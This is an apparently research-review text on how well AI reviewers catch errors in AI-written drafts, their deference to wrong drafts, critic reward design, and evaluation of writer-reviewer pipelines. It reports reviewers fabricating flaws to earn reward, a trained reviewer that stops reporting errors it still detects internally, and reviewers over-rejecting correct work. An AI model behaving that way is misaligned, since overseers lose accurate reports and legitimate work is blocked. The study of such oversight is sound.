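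Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026), in *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, compared the outcomes of whole pull requests. Projects merged 45.2% of the 281 that only AI tools had reviewed and 68.4% of the 1,176 that only people had reviewed. Of the 98 AI-reviewed pull requests closed without merging, 59 had mostly "noisy" comments, meaning that few contained keywords associated with serious problems. The researchers conclude that noise contributed to abandonment, but they measured it only in the abandoned pull requests, so the merged ones may have had equally noisy reviews. The merge rate may also be lower for AI-only reviews because people don't bother to review changes they never intended to merge.

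### One developer's log

Paddo's own log looks like strong evidence for using a second model. Between 20 September and 27 October 2026, Codex, Grok or Gemini reviewed code 51 times after Claude had reviewed the same change. In 45 of those reviews, the second model reported at least one bug that Claude checked and confirmed, and in 29 at least one of these bugs was serious. The bugs included a refund counted twice after a payment timeout and a file path that let one user read another's files. About a quarter of the second models' findings were wrong.

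The 29 reviews covered only about ten changes, and 12 of the reviews were of one large pull request. Some of the bugs found in its later rounds may have come from earlier fixes, as paddo acknowledges. In other cases the code had changed between the two reviews, so Claude may never have seen the bug. Claude had also reviewed at a medium effort setting. A small model extracted the counts from the reports, and paddo spot-checked them.

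Even with cleaner records, the log would lack a second Claude review of the same changes to serve as a control. In Song's test on planted errors, a second Claude review also found errors that the first had missed, though fewer than GPT-5.4 added, so part of the benefit of a second model may come from having any second review. Paddo has some evidence that Claude repeats its mistakes. On one coding task, Claude Opus failed the same two tests in all four runs, while Gemini 4 Argon passed them every time. But that task tested writing code, and a model might still catch a mistake in review that it makes when writing. The log is a good reason to run the comparison with a second Claude review, but it can't be used to measure how much a second model helps.

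Records from a laboratory also include only the errors that somebody caught. In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026), a person and several AI agents ran X-ray experiments together, and the same participant introduced, caught and fixed the error in only 7–13% of corrections. Participants clearly made many of the corrections by checking one another's work. For example, an agent caught a value that the person had entered wrongly by a factor of ten.

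### Reviews of scientific papers

Expert judgement can show whether a reported problem is real, which records of code changes can't. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), Kim, Yoon and colleagues had 45 scientists spend 469 hours judging 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers published in *Nature* and its sister journals. The criticisms came from the journals' peer reviewers and from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. The models received the version of each paper submitted for review, along with any data and code.

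| Reviewer | Correct | Correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Top-rated person on each paper | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |
| Lowest-rated person on each paper | 79.1% | 36.2% |

Between 14% and 18% of the AI criticisms were therefore wrong or unclear. A larger share of them still met all three standards than of the best human reviewer's criticisms, though only GPT-5.2's lead was statistically significant. The AI reviewers could make at most five points per paper, while people had no limit and made about nine on average. The limit may have raised the AI reviewers' percentages by leading them to leave out weaker points. The judgements are also uncertain, since two scientists who rated the same criticism disagreed about its correctness 14% of the time.

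Of the AI criticisms, 26% matched nothing in the human reviews, and the scientists judged 82% of these to be correct. An AI reviewer can thus find real problems that a human panel missed. Additional AI reviewers contribute less because their criticisms overlap more than people's do. Pairs of criticisms from two different models made the same point 21% of the time, compared with about 3% for pairs from two people. One AI reviewer raised 26.9% of the points that a human reviewer had made, and all three together raised 46.3%. If they had covered those points independently, the total would have been about 61%.

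The study suggests that three leading models form a less varied panel than three scientists. Its percentages don't measure recall, because nobody knows how many problems the papers contained. The study also doesn't test whether a model overlooks errors in text a model wrote, because people wrote the papers.

### The person who makes the final decision

Many systems leave the final decision to a person, who may defer to an AI's answer as a second model might. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions, including whether an AI had lied, whether a robot's plan was safe and whether a factual claim was right.

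Some people worked without help. Others saw up to three answers from Claude Sonnet, each with a short reason, in random order and with no indication of which one the model preferred. A third group worked through subtasks set by Gemini, which had already filled in most of them on at least one of the tests. The researchers used the most common answer among three people as the human answer.

| Assistance | Right on all questions | Right where the model alone was wrong: unassisted | Assisted |
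|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet's candidate answers | 61.7% | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Gemini's subtasks | 64.5% | 36.2% | 21.8% |

People got 62.5% of all questions right without assistance, so assistance barely changed their overall accuracy. Out of 100 typical questions, Claude Sonnet alone got about 35 wrong. Unassisted people answered about 13 of those 35 correctly, while people assisted by Sonnet answered only about 7 correctly. On the other 65, assistance gave people about 5 more correct answers. The losses and gains nearly cancelled, but assistance made people much less useful as a check on the model.

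The unassisted group did not see the model's draft, so it serves as a control, though an imperfect one. The researchers collected the groups in separate studies and can't establish that assignment was random. They also identified the model's errors from the answers it gave when working alone, which could differ from the advice people saw. On two of the eight tests, the model could search the web when answering alone but not when assisting.

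Offering alternatives didn't solve the problem. On a test of detecting lies, when Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but another candidate was right, only 11% of the people who chose a listed answer chose the right one. Picking at random would have done better, since there were at most three candidates. People couldn't see which answer Sonnet preferred, so they can't have been following its ranking. They may have been persuaded by the reasons it gave, or the wrong answer may have looked plausible to both them and Sonnet.

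On a safety task, assistance also made people less accurate at judging detailed unsafe robot plans. Unassisted people judged 89.7% of these plans correctly, compared with 81.2% for people who saw Sonnet's candidates and 84.9% for those who worked through Gemini's subtasks. Accuracy on safe plans rose with assistance, so a team that looked only at the combined score could miss that more dangerous plans were getting through.

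## Trials of prompts, tools and training that aim to improve checking

Prompts, tools and training meant to reduce missed errors can change the information the reviewer has, how well it uses that information, or how readily it objects. To distinguish a better reviewer from one that only objects more often, a trial has to include both correct and wrong drafts, but several trials left out correct drafts.

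### Instructions to look for faults

In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, a prompt that stressed verification raised error detection from 12.1% to 22.2%. Two open models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, reviewed 55 machine-learning papers containing 145 planted errors. A review got credit only if it identified both the location and the nature of an error, so vague complaints did not count.

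The study gives no false-alarm rate for that prompt, because the models used it only on papers with planted errors. The prompt also told them to check numbers in the abstract against the results, and descriptions of figures against the figures, and errors had been planted in both places. The gain might be smaller for errors that a prompt doesn't tell models to look for. There is also some reason to worry that models invent content, since half of the reviews written without access to the figures described figures anyway.

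*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026) measured how often models accept buggy programs and how often they reject correct ones. The study gave five models a correct and a buggy program for each of more than 700 programming tasks and asked whether each program met the task description. It compared three prompts. The shortest asked for a yes or no, the second also asked for an explanation, and the third asked for both of these and a fix for any program that failed.

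On the HumanEval tasks, GPT-4o accepted 4 buggy programs with the shortest prompt and none with the longest, but the number of correct programs it rejected rose from 43 to 120, out of 164. On MBPP, a larger set, the number of buggy programs it accepted fell from 19 to almost none, while the number of correct programs it rejected rose from 184 to 451, or about 14 extra false alarms for each extra bug caught.

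Better reasoning probably doesn't explain the change, because the longest prompt requested the verdict before the analysis. The request to explain and fix any fault seems to have been enough to lower the threshold for reporting one. The effect varied between models, and asking for an explanation made Mistral Small more lenient on HumanEval.

Jin and Chen also sorted 4,190 explanations that models gave for rejecting correct programs. In nearly half, the model claimed a logic error, often without giving an input on which the program would fail. In another 14%, it relied on a requirement that the description didn't contain. Some of these objections may be more reasonable than they look, since MBPP descriptions are often a single sentence and leave a lot open.

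*Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (Jin and Chen, 2025), an earlier paper by the same researchers, tested a prompt meant to reduce such rejections. The prompt told the model to describe what the program should do, then what it does, and then compare the two. With this prompt, GPT-4o accepted 85.4% of correct HumanEval programs, up from 52.4%. However, the test included only correct programs, so a reviewer that accepted everything would have scored 100%.

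### Describing success before judging

Models that judge the work of computer-using agents tend to make the opposite mistake and approve flawed behaviour. In *Let's Think in Two Steps*, Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025) showed models the screenshots and actions from about 1,300 attempts at web and desktop tasks. GPT-4.1 Mini approved 60% of the failed attempts. The researchers call this tendency agreement bias, and they found it even when the agent and the reviewer came from different developers.

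Majority voting among repeated judgements barely helped, because a single judgement from the standard reviewer was right only 48% of the time on failed web tasks.

The proposed remedy, Self-Grounded Verification, has two steps. The model is first given the task and the opening screenshot, and describes what a successful attempt would involve. It is then given the whole attempt and judges it with that description in the prompt. For example, if the task is to buy the cheapest product of some kind, an agent might search for the product and buy the first result. A model that has already written that the agent should compare prices is more likely to catch the agent's failure to do so.

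The table compares this method with Jin and Chen's longest prompt on HumanEval. The first two columns of results are percentages before and after each change. The other two use those percentages to roughly estimate how well the reviewer tells good work from bad (d′) and how strongly it leans towards accepting work (c).

| Change | Reviewer | Wrong work rejected | Right work rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
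| Explain and fix | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97.6 → 99.4 | 26.2 → 36.0 | 2.6 → 2.9 | −0.7 → −1.1 |
| Explain and fix | Llama 3.1 8B | 82.9 → 93.9 | 57.3 → 84.1 | 0.8 → 0.5 | −0.6 → −1.3 |
| Describe success first | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 34 → 51 | 4 → 10 | 1.3 → 1.3 | 1.1 → 0.6 |
| Describe success first | GPT-4.1 Mini | 40 → 65 | 4 → 8 | 1.5 → 1.8 | 1.0 → 0.5 |
| Describe success first | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55 → 76 | 6 → 12 | 1.7 → 1.9 | 0.7 → 0.2 |
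| Describe success first | GPT-5 | 78 → 87 | 14 → 15 | 1.9 → 2.2 | 0.2 → 0.0 |

Every reviewer in the table became more likely to object. This accounts for Flash-Lite's whole gain. GPT-5 also became better at telling successful attempts from failed ones, and it rejected only one percentage point more of the successful ones. Claude's apparent improvement in d′ depends on three buggy programs. The lower threshold for objecting helped the reviewers of agents, which were lenient, but hurt the code reviewers, which were already too strict.

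Some of the new rejections may also have been fair, because the benchmark's scripts pass an agent that buys the first result without checking whether it is the cheapest, as long as it happens to be.

Better verdicts helped agents complete more tasks when the reviewer could send them back mid-task. On web tasks, agents completed 54% with Self-Grounded Verification, 46% with an ordinary reviewer and 45% with no reviewer. On desktop tasks, the figures were 27%, 24% and 22%.

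Agreement bias looks more like deference than inability, because the model can describe the missing steps in advance. But in the experiments by Gong and colleagues, reviewers that answered a question before seeing the draft still abandoned correct answers. The results may differ because a reviewer can check a list of requirements item by item but has to weigh a rival answer as a whole.

### Access to sources

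No threshold will help a reviewer that has nothing to compare the draft with. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) tested this with short AI-written briefs on company finances. Each brief gave nine figures from filings published after the models' training data ended, and some contained one planted error, such as a figure from the wrong quarter. The reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time.

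| Lookups allowed | Planted errors corrected (25 briefs each) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 32% |
| 3 | 48% |
| 9 | 100% |

Nine lookups were enough to check every line. With only one lookup, the reviewer picked a line that exposed the error about twice as often as a random choice would have, so the draft contained some clues. Errors that used another company's figure were the easiest to catch, perhaps because the same number appeared twice in the brief.

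The reviewer also checked every line of 20 briefs without errors and changed nothing. With only 20 briefs, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 14%, but the result suggests that the lookups improved detection without making the reviewer object to everything.

Lijo then let the reviewer decide how much to check. The prompt specified 3 minutes for each lookup and a loss of 10 hours for each missed error, so checking all nine lines would save time on average if more than 4.5% of drafts had an error (27 minutes divided by 600), and 30% did. When the prompt gave the true error rate, no errors got through. When it gave a rate of 3%, the reviewer looked up nothing in 29 of 40 briefs, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure.

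A warning to treat the stated rate as unverified hardly helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, the model called the rate unverified and then made no lookups. Across all three versions, the model left 16 errors uncorrected, each time without having looked at a line that would have exposed the error. It corrected the error in all 20 reviews where it did look at such a line.

In the final output, these misses look the same as cases where a reviewer defers to a wrong draft despite contrary evidence, but here the reviewer never saw any contrary evidence. Gong and colleagues' reviewers had the right passages and still followed wrong drafts. Those models were older, and drawing an answer from several passages is harder than comparing two numbers, so it's unclear which difference matters more.

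### Checks the reviewer runs itself

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, built a reviewer that gathers its own evidence. One model call turns the writer's work into claims. Another works out the requirements from the task alone, so that the writer's account can't lower the standard. Other calls challenge those requirements, propose and run checks, and audit the results. Ordinary code then combines the results into a verdict, and a check that fails to run never counts as a pass.

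The researchers tested the system on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, using five recorded attempts at each task. On 36 tasks, some attempts had passed and others had failed. The system's top-ranked attempts included a passing one on 30 of these tasks, compared with 24 when the same model, GPT-5.6 Luna, scored the written records without running anything. However, the system's rankings allow ties, and a task counted as a success if any top-ranked attempt had passed, so a reviewer that ranked every attempt equal would have scored 36. The comparison may therefore overstate the system's advantage.

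Two of the six misses happened because the reviewer used the writer's own results as evidence. In one, the task was to find the document fifth most similar to a query. The reviewer checked the submitted document against the writer's own incorrect ranking and approved it. A stronger model, GPT-5.6 Terra, confirmed only that the writer had reported that ranking, and withheld full approval. But both models approved a database recovery after checking it against the database that the writer had repaired. A reviewer can therefore run a check and still defer to the writer if the check relies on the writer's results.

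Two more misses were false alarms, in which the model read the task too literally and rejected the only passing attempt. Terra was also prone to this. Both models rejected a working video program because it imported `sys`, a standard Python module that the task hadn't listed.

Other apparent false alarms were real errors. One program for finding eigenvalues had passed the benchmark, but the reviewer tested it on 4,083 arrays and found one for which the program's answer violated a condition stated in the task. The benchmark had checked correctness on only one matrix of each size.

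Agents also solved more tasks when they used the system while working. With it, an agent solved 73 of 87 Terminal-Bench tasks instead of 63, and 45 of 50 security tasks instead of 37. On one mathematics problem, the agent first reached the same wrong answer with and without the reviewer. The reviewer disproved that answer, and the agent then found the right one. The reviewer clearly detected an error in that case, but the overall gains are harder to attribute to detection. Work with the reviewer took about ten times as long, and on Terminal-Bench an agent that tried to finish without approval had to keep working. Sun and colleagues didn't test how much the extra time and attempts would have achieved without the reviewer.

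### Training critics with rewards

Training could in principle improve the reviewer's ability to detect errors as well as its threshold for flagging them. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many responses, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The scoring rule determines how the reviewer balances missed errors against false alarms, even if its designers didn't intend it to.

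The simplest training rule rewards a reviewer for reaching the right verdict, as *SWE-Critix* (2026) does for reviews of coding agents' work. The rule's effect depends on the mix of training examples. *Critique to Verify* (2025) reports that a reviewer trained on unbalanced data learned to reject almost everything, and that training on equal numbers of right and wrong solutions solved the problem.

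A reviewer can also reach the right verdict for an invented reason. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to score proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1, rewarding it more the closer its score was to an expert's. The model could earn the full reward by giving a flawed proof the right score and describing a flaw that wasn't there. So they trained a second model to rate whether the reported flaws were real and justified the score, and multiplied the first model's reward by that rating. The average rating of the reviews rose from 0.85 to 0.96, but the proof scores were no more accurate. The second model supplied both the rewards and these ratings, so the explanations may have improved less than the ratings suggest.

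### Setting the price of an objection

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, worked out how large the reward for a real finding needs to be. Their reviewer reads a program and either calls it correct or calls it buggy and gives an input on which it fails. A program can verify the second answer by running that input. The reward for "correct" is b and doesn't depend on any check, while a working counterexample earns r. If the model's counterexamples work a fraction p of the time, then on a buggy program it can expect pr from looking for the bug and b from passing the program. Training should therefore encourage it to look when

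pr / b > 1.

One of the two code models had a p of 0.735, so a working counterexample had to be worth at least 1.36 times as much as a verdict of "correct". When pr/b was 0.95, both models learned to call most buggy programs correct. At a ratio of 2, they still recognised correct programs about as often as before training (79% and 78% of the time). At 3, they identified 93% and 87% of buggy programs, but recognised only 45% and 52% of correct ones. Each result comes from one training run per model.

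Too large a reward does harm because training that makes the model more likely to answer "buggy" on buggy programs also makes it more likely to give that answer on correct ones.

A reviewer that has stopped reporting errors may still detect them internally. In a related experiment on logic puzzles, Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a simple classifier to a model's internal activity before training. Training then taught some copies of the model to give the unchecked answer almost every time, even where it was wrong. In those copies, the same classifier could still distinguish puzzles where the unchecked answer was right from those where it was wrong, with a score of 0.92 to 0.99, where 0.5 is chance.

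### Penalties for unnecessary changes

Reviewers that rewrite the draft need a different penalty because their false alarms are needless edits. In *PreciseCoder*, Zhan, Chai and colleagues (2026) trained models to repair programs, then gave them programs to fix that were already correct. The results below are for the smallest model, Qwen3.5-4B.

| Training reward | Buggy programs repaired | Correct programs left alone | Correct programs broken |
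|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 36.5% | 30.6% | 19.3% |
| Passing tests | 55.1% | 19.3% | 17.8% |
| Passing tests and precise edits | 55.3% | 48.0% | 13.5% |

Every program in the training set had a bug, so the first reward gave the model no incentive to leave code alone. Passing the tests made up two thirds of the second reward. The other third combined the share of edited lines that the repair needed with the share of faults repaired. The trained model made more repairs and fewer needless changes than the original model, and raising or lowering a threshold couldn't have produced both improvements. It still edited about half of the correct programs.

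In *ReCrit*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a model to reconsider its own answers to science questions after criticism, so the method targets the response to a review, not the review itself. The model gained 1 point for repairing a wrong answer and 0.6 for keeping a right one, and lost 0.1 for keeping a wrong answer and 1 for spoiling a right one. Repairing a wrong answer therefore scores 1.1 points more than keeping it, and spoiling a right answer scores 1.6 points less than keeping it. A change raises the expected reward only if it is about one and a half times as likely to repair as to spoil. A reward for the final answer alone would set that ratio at one, and it gave little improvement in the researchers' tests. With the full method, average accuracy after criticism rose from 38.2% to 51.5% for a 4-billion-parameter model. The system also used a separate module to settle the final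 answer, so the reward may not account for all of the gain.

For open-ended reviews, designers have to approximate these rewards and penalties. *Sphinx* (2026) rewards comments on code changes for covering items on a checklist, but reduces the reward for long comments because length alone tends to increase coverage. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) compares each reported flaw in a proof with expert annotations, but doesn't count objections raised after the first fatal error as false alarms.

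### Work by other writers

A critic trained on mistakes from one source may learn the patterns of that source and do worse on mistakes from others. This risk applies to *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly* (2026), where the training data for a small critic came from the answers of a single model, Qwen3-8B. Bottman and Oblomkov tested their reviewers on new programs, but the bugs came from the same kind of one-place change as in training.

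Zhan and colleagues provide better evidence of transfer. They trained their models only on artificial single-line bugs, but the models also resolved more real problems in public software projects and broke fewer projects that needed no repair. Adding reasoning written by their 9-billion-parameter model to the prompt raised the edit precision of GPT-5.6 Sol and four other models by 4.6 to 12.4 percentage points, while the number of programs they repaired stayed about the same.

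*ProReviewer* (2026) tested a trained critic on 115 scientific papers with one planted error each. The critic, which has 8 billion parameters, found 27% of the errors, while the best prompted system, built on a 397-billion-parameter model, found 21%. Some of the errors counted as missed appeared in the critic's working notes but not in the review it submitted.

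## How to evaluate a writer and reviewer pipeline

A team can't predict from published results how its own pipeline will behave, because error detection and deference depend on the writer, the reviewer and the task. The team has to test its own two models, ideally on a few hundred items with known answers from its own work.

### Five runs on the same items

- Draft alone: the writer answers every item, and the team saves the answers.
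- Reviewer alone: the reviewer model answers the same items without seeing a draft.
- Review: the reviewer reads the saved draft and gives a final answer.
- Null or altered draft: the reviewer gets the same instruction with a placeholder, or with a draft whose conclusion the team has changed.
- Equal-cost baseline: the team spends the pipeline's budget another way, such as on two drafts and a rule for choosing between them, or on a fresh-session review by the writer's own model.

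Comparing the runs in pairs answers different questions:

| Comparison | Question |
|---|---|
| Review and draft alone | Does review improve the writer's work? |
| Review and reviewer alone | Does reading the draft help this reviewer or hurt it? |
| Review and null draft | Does the draft's content help or hurt when the instruction stays the same? |
| Null draft and reviewer alone | What do the review instruction and the form of a draft change by themselves? |
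| Review and altered draft | Does the final answer follow the draft's conclusion? |
| Review and equal-cost baseline | Is review a good use of the second call? |

If the reviewer only accepts or rejects drafts, verifier gain can replace the first comparison.

Every review run should use the same saved drafts, since generating new ones would add random variation to the results. The reviewer-alone run has to be a separate call without the draft. Zhang and Shrestha (2026), in *Review Rarely Beats the Stronger Model*, also tried asking the reviewer to give its own answer first in a prompt that already contained the draft, and found that this answer was not independent of the draft.

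An evaluation should count failed calls separately from acceptances, because many pipelines keep the draft when a review fails, which looks like deference. In an initial run for *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, a provider's rate limit cut off 29% of one reviewer's reviews, and the program recorded the empty text as acceptance.

### The stronger model and the equal-cost baseline

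Most studies compare the final answer with the draft. Zhang and Shrestha also compared the final answer with the answer from whichever of the two models was more accurate alone. They paired 12 open models in 48 ways and had each model in a pair review the other, giving 96 combinations of writer and reviewer across mathematics, knowledge, code and reasoning. Review beat the stronger model working alone in only 9 of the 96.

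Their largest gain over a draft came when Qwen3-8B reviewed Llama-3.1-8B's mathematics. Accuracy rose by 33.2 points, but Qwen3-8B alone scored 6.4 points higher than the pair. One problem was to count the natural numbers below 1,000 that have exactly three divisors. These are the squares of the primes up to 31, so there are 11. Llama listed the primes only up to 29 and answered 10. Qwen answered 11 when it worked alone. When it reviewed Llama's draft, it worked out the correct limit but then listed the primes only up to 29, as Llama had, and answered 10.

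With two calls for either method, choosing between the models' independent answers scored 4.2 points higher than review when the stronger model reviewed, and 2.7 points higher when the weaker one did. It was also cheaper in every pair. These models are small or old and worked without extended reasoning, so the size of the effect may not carry over to current models, but the two baselines are still easy to add.

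A comparison at equal resources needs a rule for cases where the amounts don't match exactly. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) proposes one. Evaluators can credit a gain to collaboration only if the pipeline beats a baseline that used at least as much of the chosen resource. They can rule out such a gain if a baseline scored at least as well as the pipeline while using no more of that resource. In nine published studies, multi-agent systems beat a single model run in 123 comparisons, but 53 of these no longer showed a gain when the single model could draw several samples.

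Xiang and colleagues' coding results illustrate both parts of the rule. Claude alone did slightly better than Claude reviewing GPT-5.5's drafts, at about half the cost, so the review pipeline brought no gain over Claude alone in that sample. GPT-5.5 did better when it reviewed its own drafts than in a single attempt, but reviewing cost an extra 12 cents per task, and the comparison doesn't show that this was better than spending the money on something else.

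The resource to match could be money, elapsed time, tokens or calls to outside tools, and the team should choose it before seeing the results. Money is often the easiest to compare. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) matched requested budgets because the provider's reported token counts were too unreliable.

The right baseline also depends on the decision the evaluation is meant to inform. Comparing the pipeline with two independent drafts tests whether review works better than another attempt. To test whether a second model adds anything beyond a second look, the baseline should be a review by the writer's own model in a fresh session.

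### Two rates of deference

From the saved answers, a team can calculate how often deference did harm and how often it helped:

- Harmful deference rate: among wrong drafts on items the reviewer solves alone, the share where it ends with the draft's wrong answer.
- Useful deference rate: among correct drafts on items the reviewer fails alone, the share where it keeps the draft's answer.

A good reviewer has a low harmful rate and a high useful rate. Both rates are 100% for a reviewer that always copies the draft, and close to zero for one that always substitutes its own answer. If the final answer is always either the draft's or the reviewer's own, these rates are 1 − a and 1 − b in the accounting formula given earlier.

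Research on people who take advice from AI uses similar categories. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts a case as over-reliance when a person starts with the right answer and changes it after wrong advice. It excludes cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start, since nobody can tell whether the advice had any influence. Likewise, an item on which the reviewer's solo answers all match the draft can't count toward either rate, so a team can calculate both rates without its answer key.

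The harmful deference rate counts only final answers that repeat the draft's particular mistake. Otherwise, any new error made during review would count as deference. Zhang and Shrestha report a similar measure. On questions that the reviewer got right working alone and the writer got wrong, the final answer was right 40% of the time when the stronger model reviewed and 17% when the weaker one did. Harmful deference could therefore be as high as 60% and 83%, respectively, but some of the wrong final answers may have been new mistakes.

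### Why "solves alone" needs repeated runs

A model can give different answers to the same question, so one correct answer doesn't show that it can solve an item reliably. Suppose 40 items have wrong drafts, and a reviewer that doesn't see the drafts has a 50% chance of solving each item. A single run would label about 20 items as solved alone. If the reviewer answered those 20 again in the same way, it would get about 10 wrong. If half of those wrong answers happened to match the drafts' answers, the harmful deference rate would appear to be 25%, though the reviewer had never seen a draft.

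Gong and colleagues' two-out-of-three rule removes many lucky successes, but an item with a 50% chance of success still passes it half the time. A team can measure the remaining effect of luck by leaving an extra draft-hidden run out of the labelling and calculating the same rate on it. The draft-hidden row in Gong and colleagues' labelling experiment was such a control, and its near-zero losses show that chance explains very little of the harm.

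The number of runs a team needs depends on its settings. Gong and colleagues used a temperature of zero, which minimizes randomness in a model's output, and one run gave the same label as three for more than 96% of items. Labels will vary more at higher temperatures. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) recommends starting with two or three runs to measure the variation. It also advises calculating uncertainty by resampling problems and never by pooling runs, because three runs of the same 400 items don't provide 1,200 independent items.

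Repeated runs can also make a small test more sensitive. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives figures for HumanEval, which has 164 problems. If two typical models each solve about half of them, their scores must differ by about 11 points to be significant when the analysis ignores that both models attempted the same problems. Comparing the models problem by problem lowers the threshold to about 8 points, and also averaging over many runs lowers it to between 2 and 4.

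### A worked example with 400 items

In this hypothetical test, the writer gets 300 of 400 items right and the reviewer gets 320 right alone.

| Draft | Reviewer alone | Items | Final answer right | Draft's wrong answer kept | New wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 50 | 27 | 20 | 3 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 50 | 3 | 40 | 7 |
| Right | Right | 270 | 266 | – | 4 |
| Right | Wrong | 30 | 16 | – | 14 |

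The reviewer made 30 repairs (27 + 3) and 18 spoils (4 + 14), so accuracy rose from 300 to 312, or from 75% to 78%. McNemar's test, with the continuity correction that Ning and colleagues used, gives

(|30 − 18| − 1)² / (30 + 18) = 121 / 48 = 2.52.

The test statistic must exceed 3.84 to be significant at the 5% level. If review were as likely to hurt as to help, a split at least this uneven would occur about 11% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from about −0.4 to +6.4 points. With 48 changes, at least 32 would have to be repairs, leaving 16 spoils, for the result to be significant.

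The same net gain can be much stronger evidence when there are fewer spoils. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, a reviewer from another model family also had a net gain of 12 items, but with 12 repairs and no spoils on 100 problems (p = 0.0005). A report should therefore give the numbers of repairs and spoils as well as the difference. If the repair and spoil rates in the hypothetical test are the true ones, the team would need about 1,100 items for an 80% chance of a significant result.

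The pipeline also got 8 fewer items right than the reviewer alone. The reviewer got 27 items right without the draft but wrong with it, and 19 items right with the draft but wrong without it. Chance could easily produce this difference (p = 0.30). On this evidence, the team can't say that the pipeline is better than either model alone, and the reviewer alone would be cheaper.

The harmful deference rate is 20 of 50, or 40%, and the useful deference rate is 16 of 30, or 53%. Their confidence intervals are about 28% to 54% and 36% to 70%, so the test doesn't show whether the reviewer defers more readily to correct drafts. Adding difficult items would supply more wrong drafts and narrow the first interval, but the overall score would no longer represent the team's ordinary work. Of the 60 wrong answers the reviewer left unchanged, 40 were on items it couldn't solve alone, so correcting most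 of them would take a more capable reviewer or better information rather than a remedy for deference.

### Drafts without a single right answer

A report or a software design can contain several errors and still be useful, so a final mark of right or wrong is too coarse. The team can instead make matched copies of each document, one clean and the others with planted errors, and have the reviewer examine each copy in a new session. The team can then measure how often the reviewer finds the planted errors and how often it reports errors in the clean copies.

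Zubeldia and colleagues spread the errors across several copies of each paper so that no copy had unusually many. Each type of error appeared once in subtle, once in clear and once in blatant form. Most systems caught more of the blatant errors, so a detection rate means little without a description of how hard the errors were to detect.

A clean copy may not be enough if the reviewer can pass the test by a shortcut. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, tested whether reviewers notice that an answer cites an internet standard that a newer document has replaced. Each faulty answer had three correct counterparts. The first cited the newer document, the second cited the old document on a date before its replacement, and the third cited an older standard that a newer one had updated but not replaced. In a pilot, the second counterpart showed that an open model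 flagged almost every old citation regardless of the date. The reviewer earned credit only if it gave the right reason for its objection.

Even these matched answers differed in an unintended way. Documents that replace a standard usually repeat much of its summary, while updates rarely do, so a reviewer could partly rely on the resemblance between summaries. A team should check its faulty and clean copies for such clues.

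Shah and colleagues also found that a reviewer can defer to a reference meant to help it. They gave reviewers a record of replacements with half the entries deleted. Of the 24 faulty answers that the deleted entries would have exposed, Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 23 when it had only the documents and 1 when it also had the record. GPT-5.5 caught 23 without the record and 9 with it. If a pipeline gives its reviewer a reference or the output of a tool, the evaluation should include a run without it.

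An evaluation should score error detection and repair separately. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* shows how much the two scores can differ. In its experiment, the writer model got 48 of 100 problems wrong and could revise each answer the reviewer rejected once.

| Reviewer | Wrong answers rejected | Repaired | Replaced with another wrong answer | Left unchanged |
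|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writer's own model | 41 | 9 | 23 | 9 |
| Model from another family | 27 | 12 | 12 | 3 |

Self-review detected 41 wrong answers, but 32 of them stayed wrong. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) similarly found that replacements for wrong answers were wrong more than half the time in every setting with enough cases to measure.

Someone has to decide whether each reported problem matches a planted error. A model can judge the matches first, but a person should then judge a random sample without seeing the model's decisions. Agreement among judges doesn't prove that they are right. Zubeldia and colleagues' three judges were unanimous on 93.5% of their first-round decisions, but the hand check described earlier found the panel slightly too generous.

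The hand check can also correct the detection rate. Suppose a program counts 60 of 100 planted errors as caught and 40 as missed. A person checks 30 of the catches and rejects 3, then checks 20 of the misses and finds that the reviewer did report 1. The corrected estimate is 60 × 0.9 + 40 × 0.05, or 56 errors caught. The person should check both groups, since checking only the catches could only lower the score. On clean copies, the person also needs to judge whether the reported problems are real.

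### Choosing a reviewer by its final answers

Choosing the reviewer with the best solo score is risky, because reviewers with equal solo scores can have opposite effects on a writer's drafts. Bui and Mai tested two such reviewers. Compared with releasing the drafts unchanged, one reduced the number of correct answers by 24 and the other increased it by 27.

Judging reviewers by their final answers requires answer keys, which can be expensive if an expert has to work out each one. Bui and Mai compared complete procedures, such as releasing the draft unchanged or releasing a particular reviewer's answer. They reduced the number of keys needed by using only those that could affect the choice of procedure. When two procedures give the same answer to an item, its key can't help choose between them.

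Suppose two reviewers release these answers:

| Item | Reviewer 1 | Reviewer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A |
| 2 | B | C |
| 3 | A | B |
| 4 | D | D |

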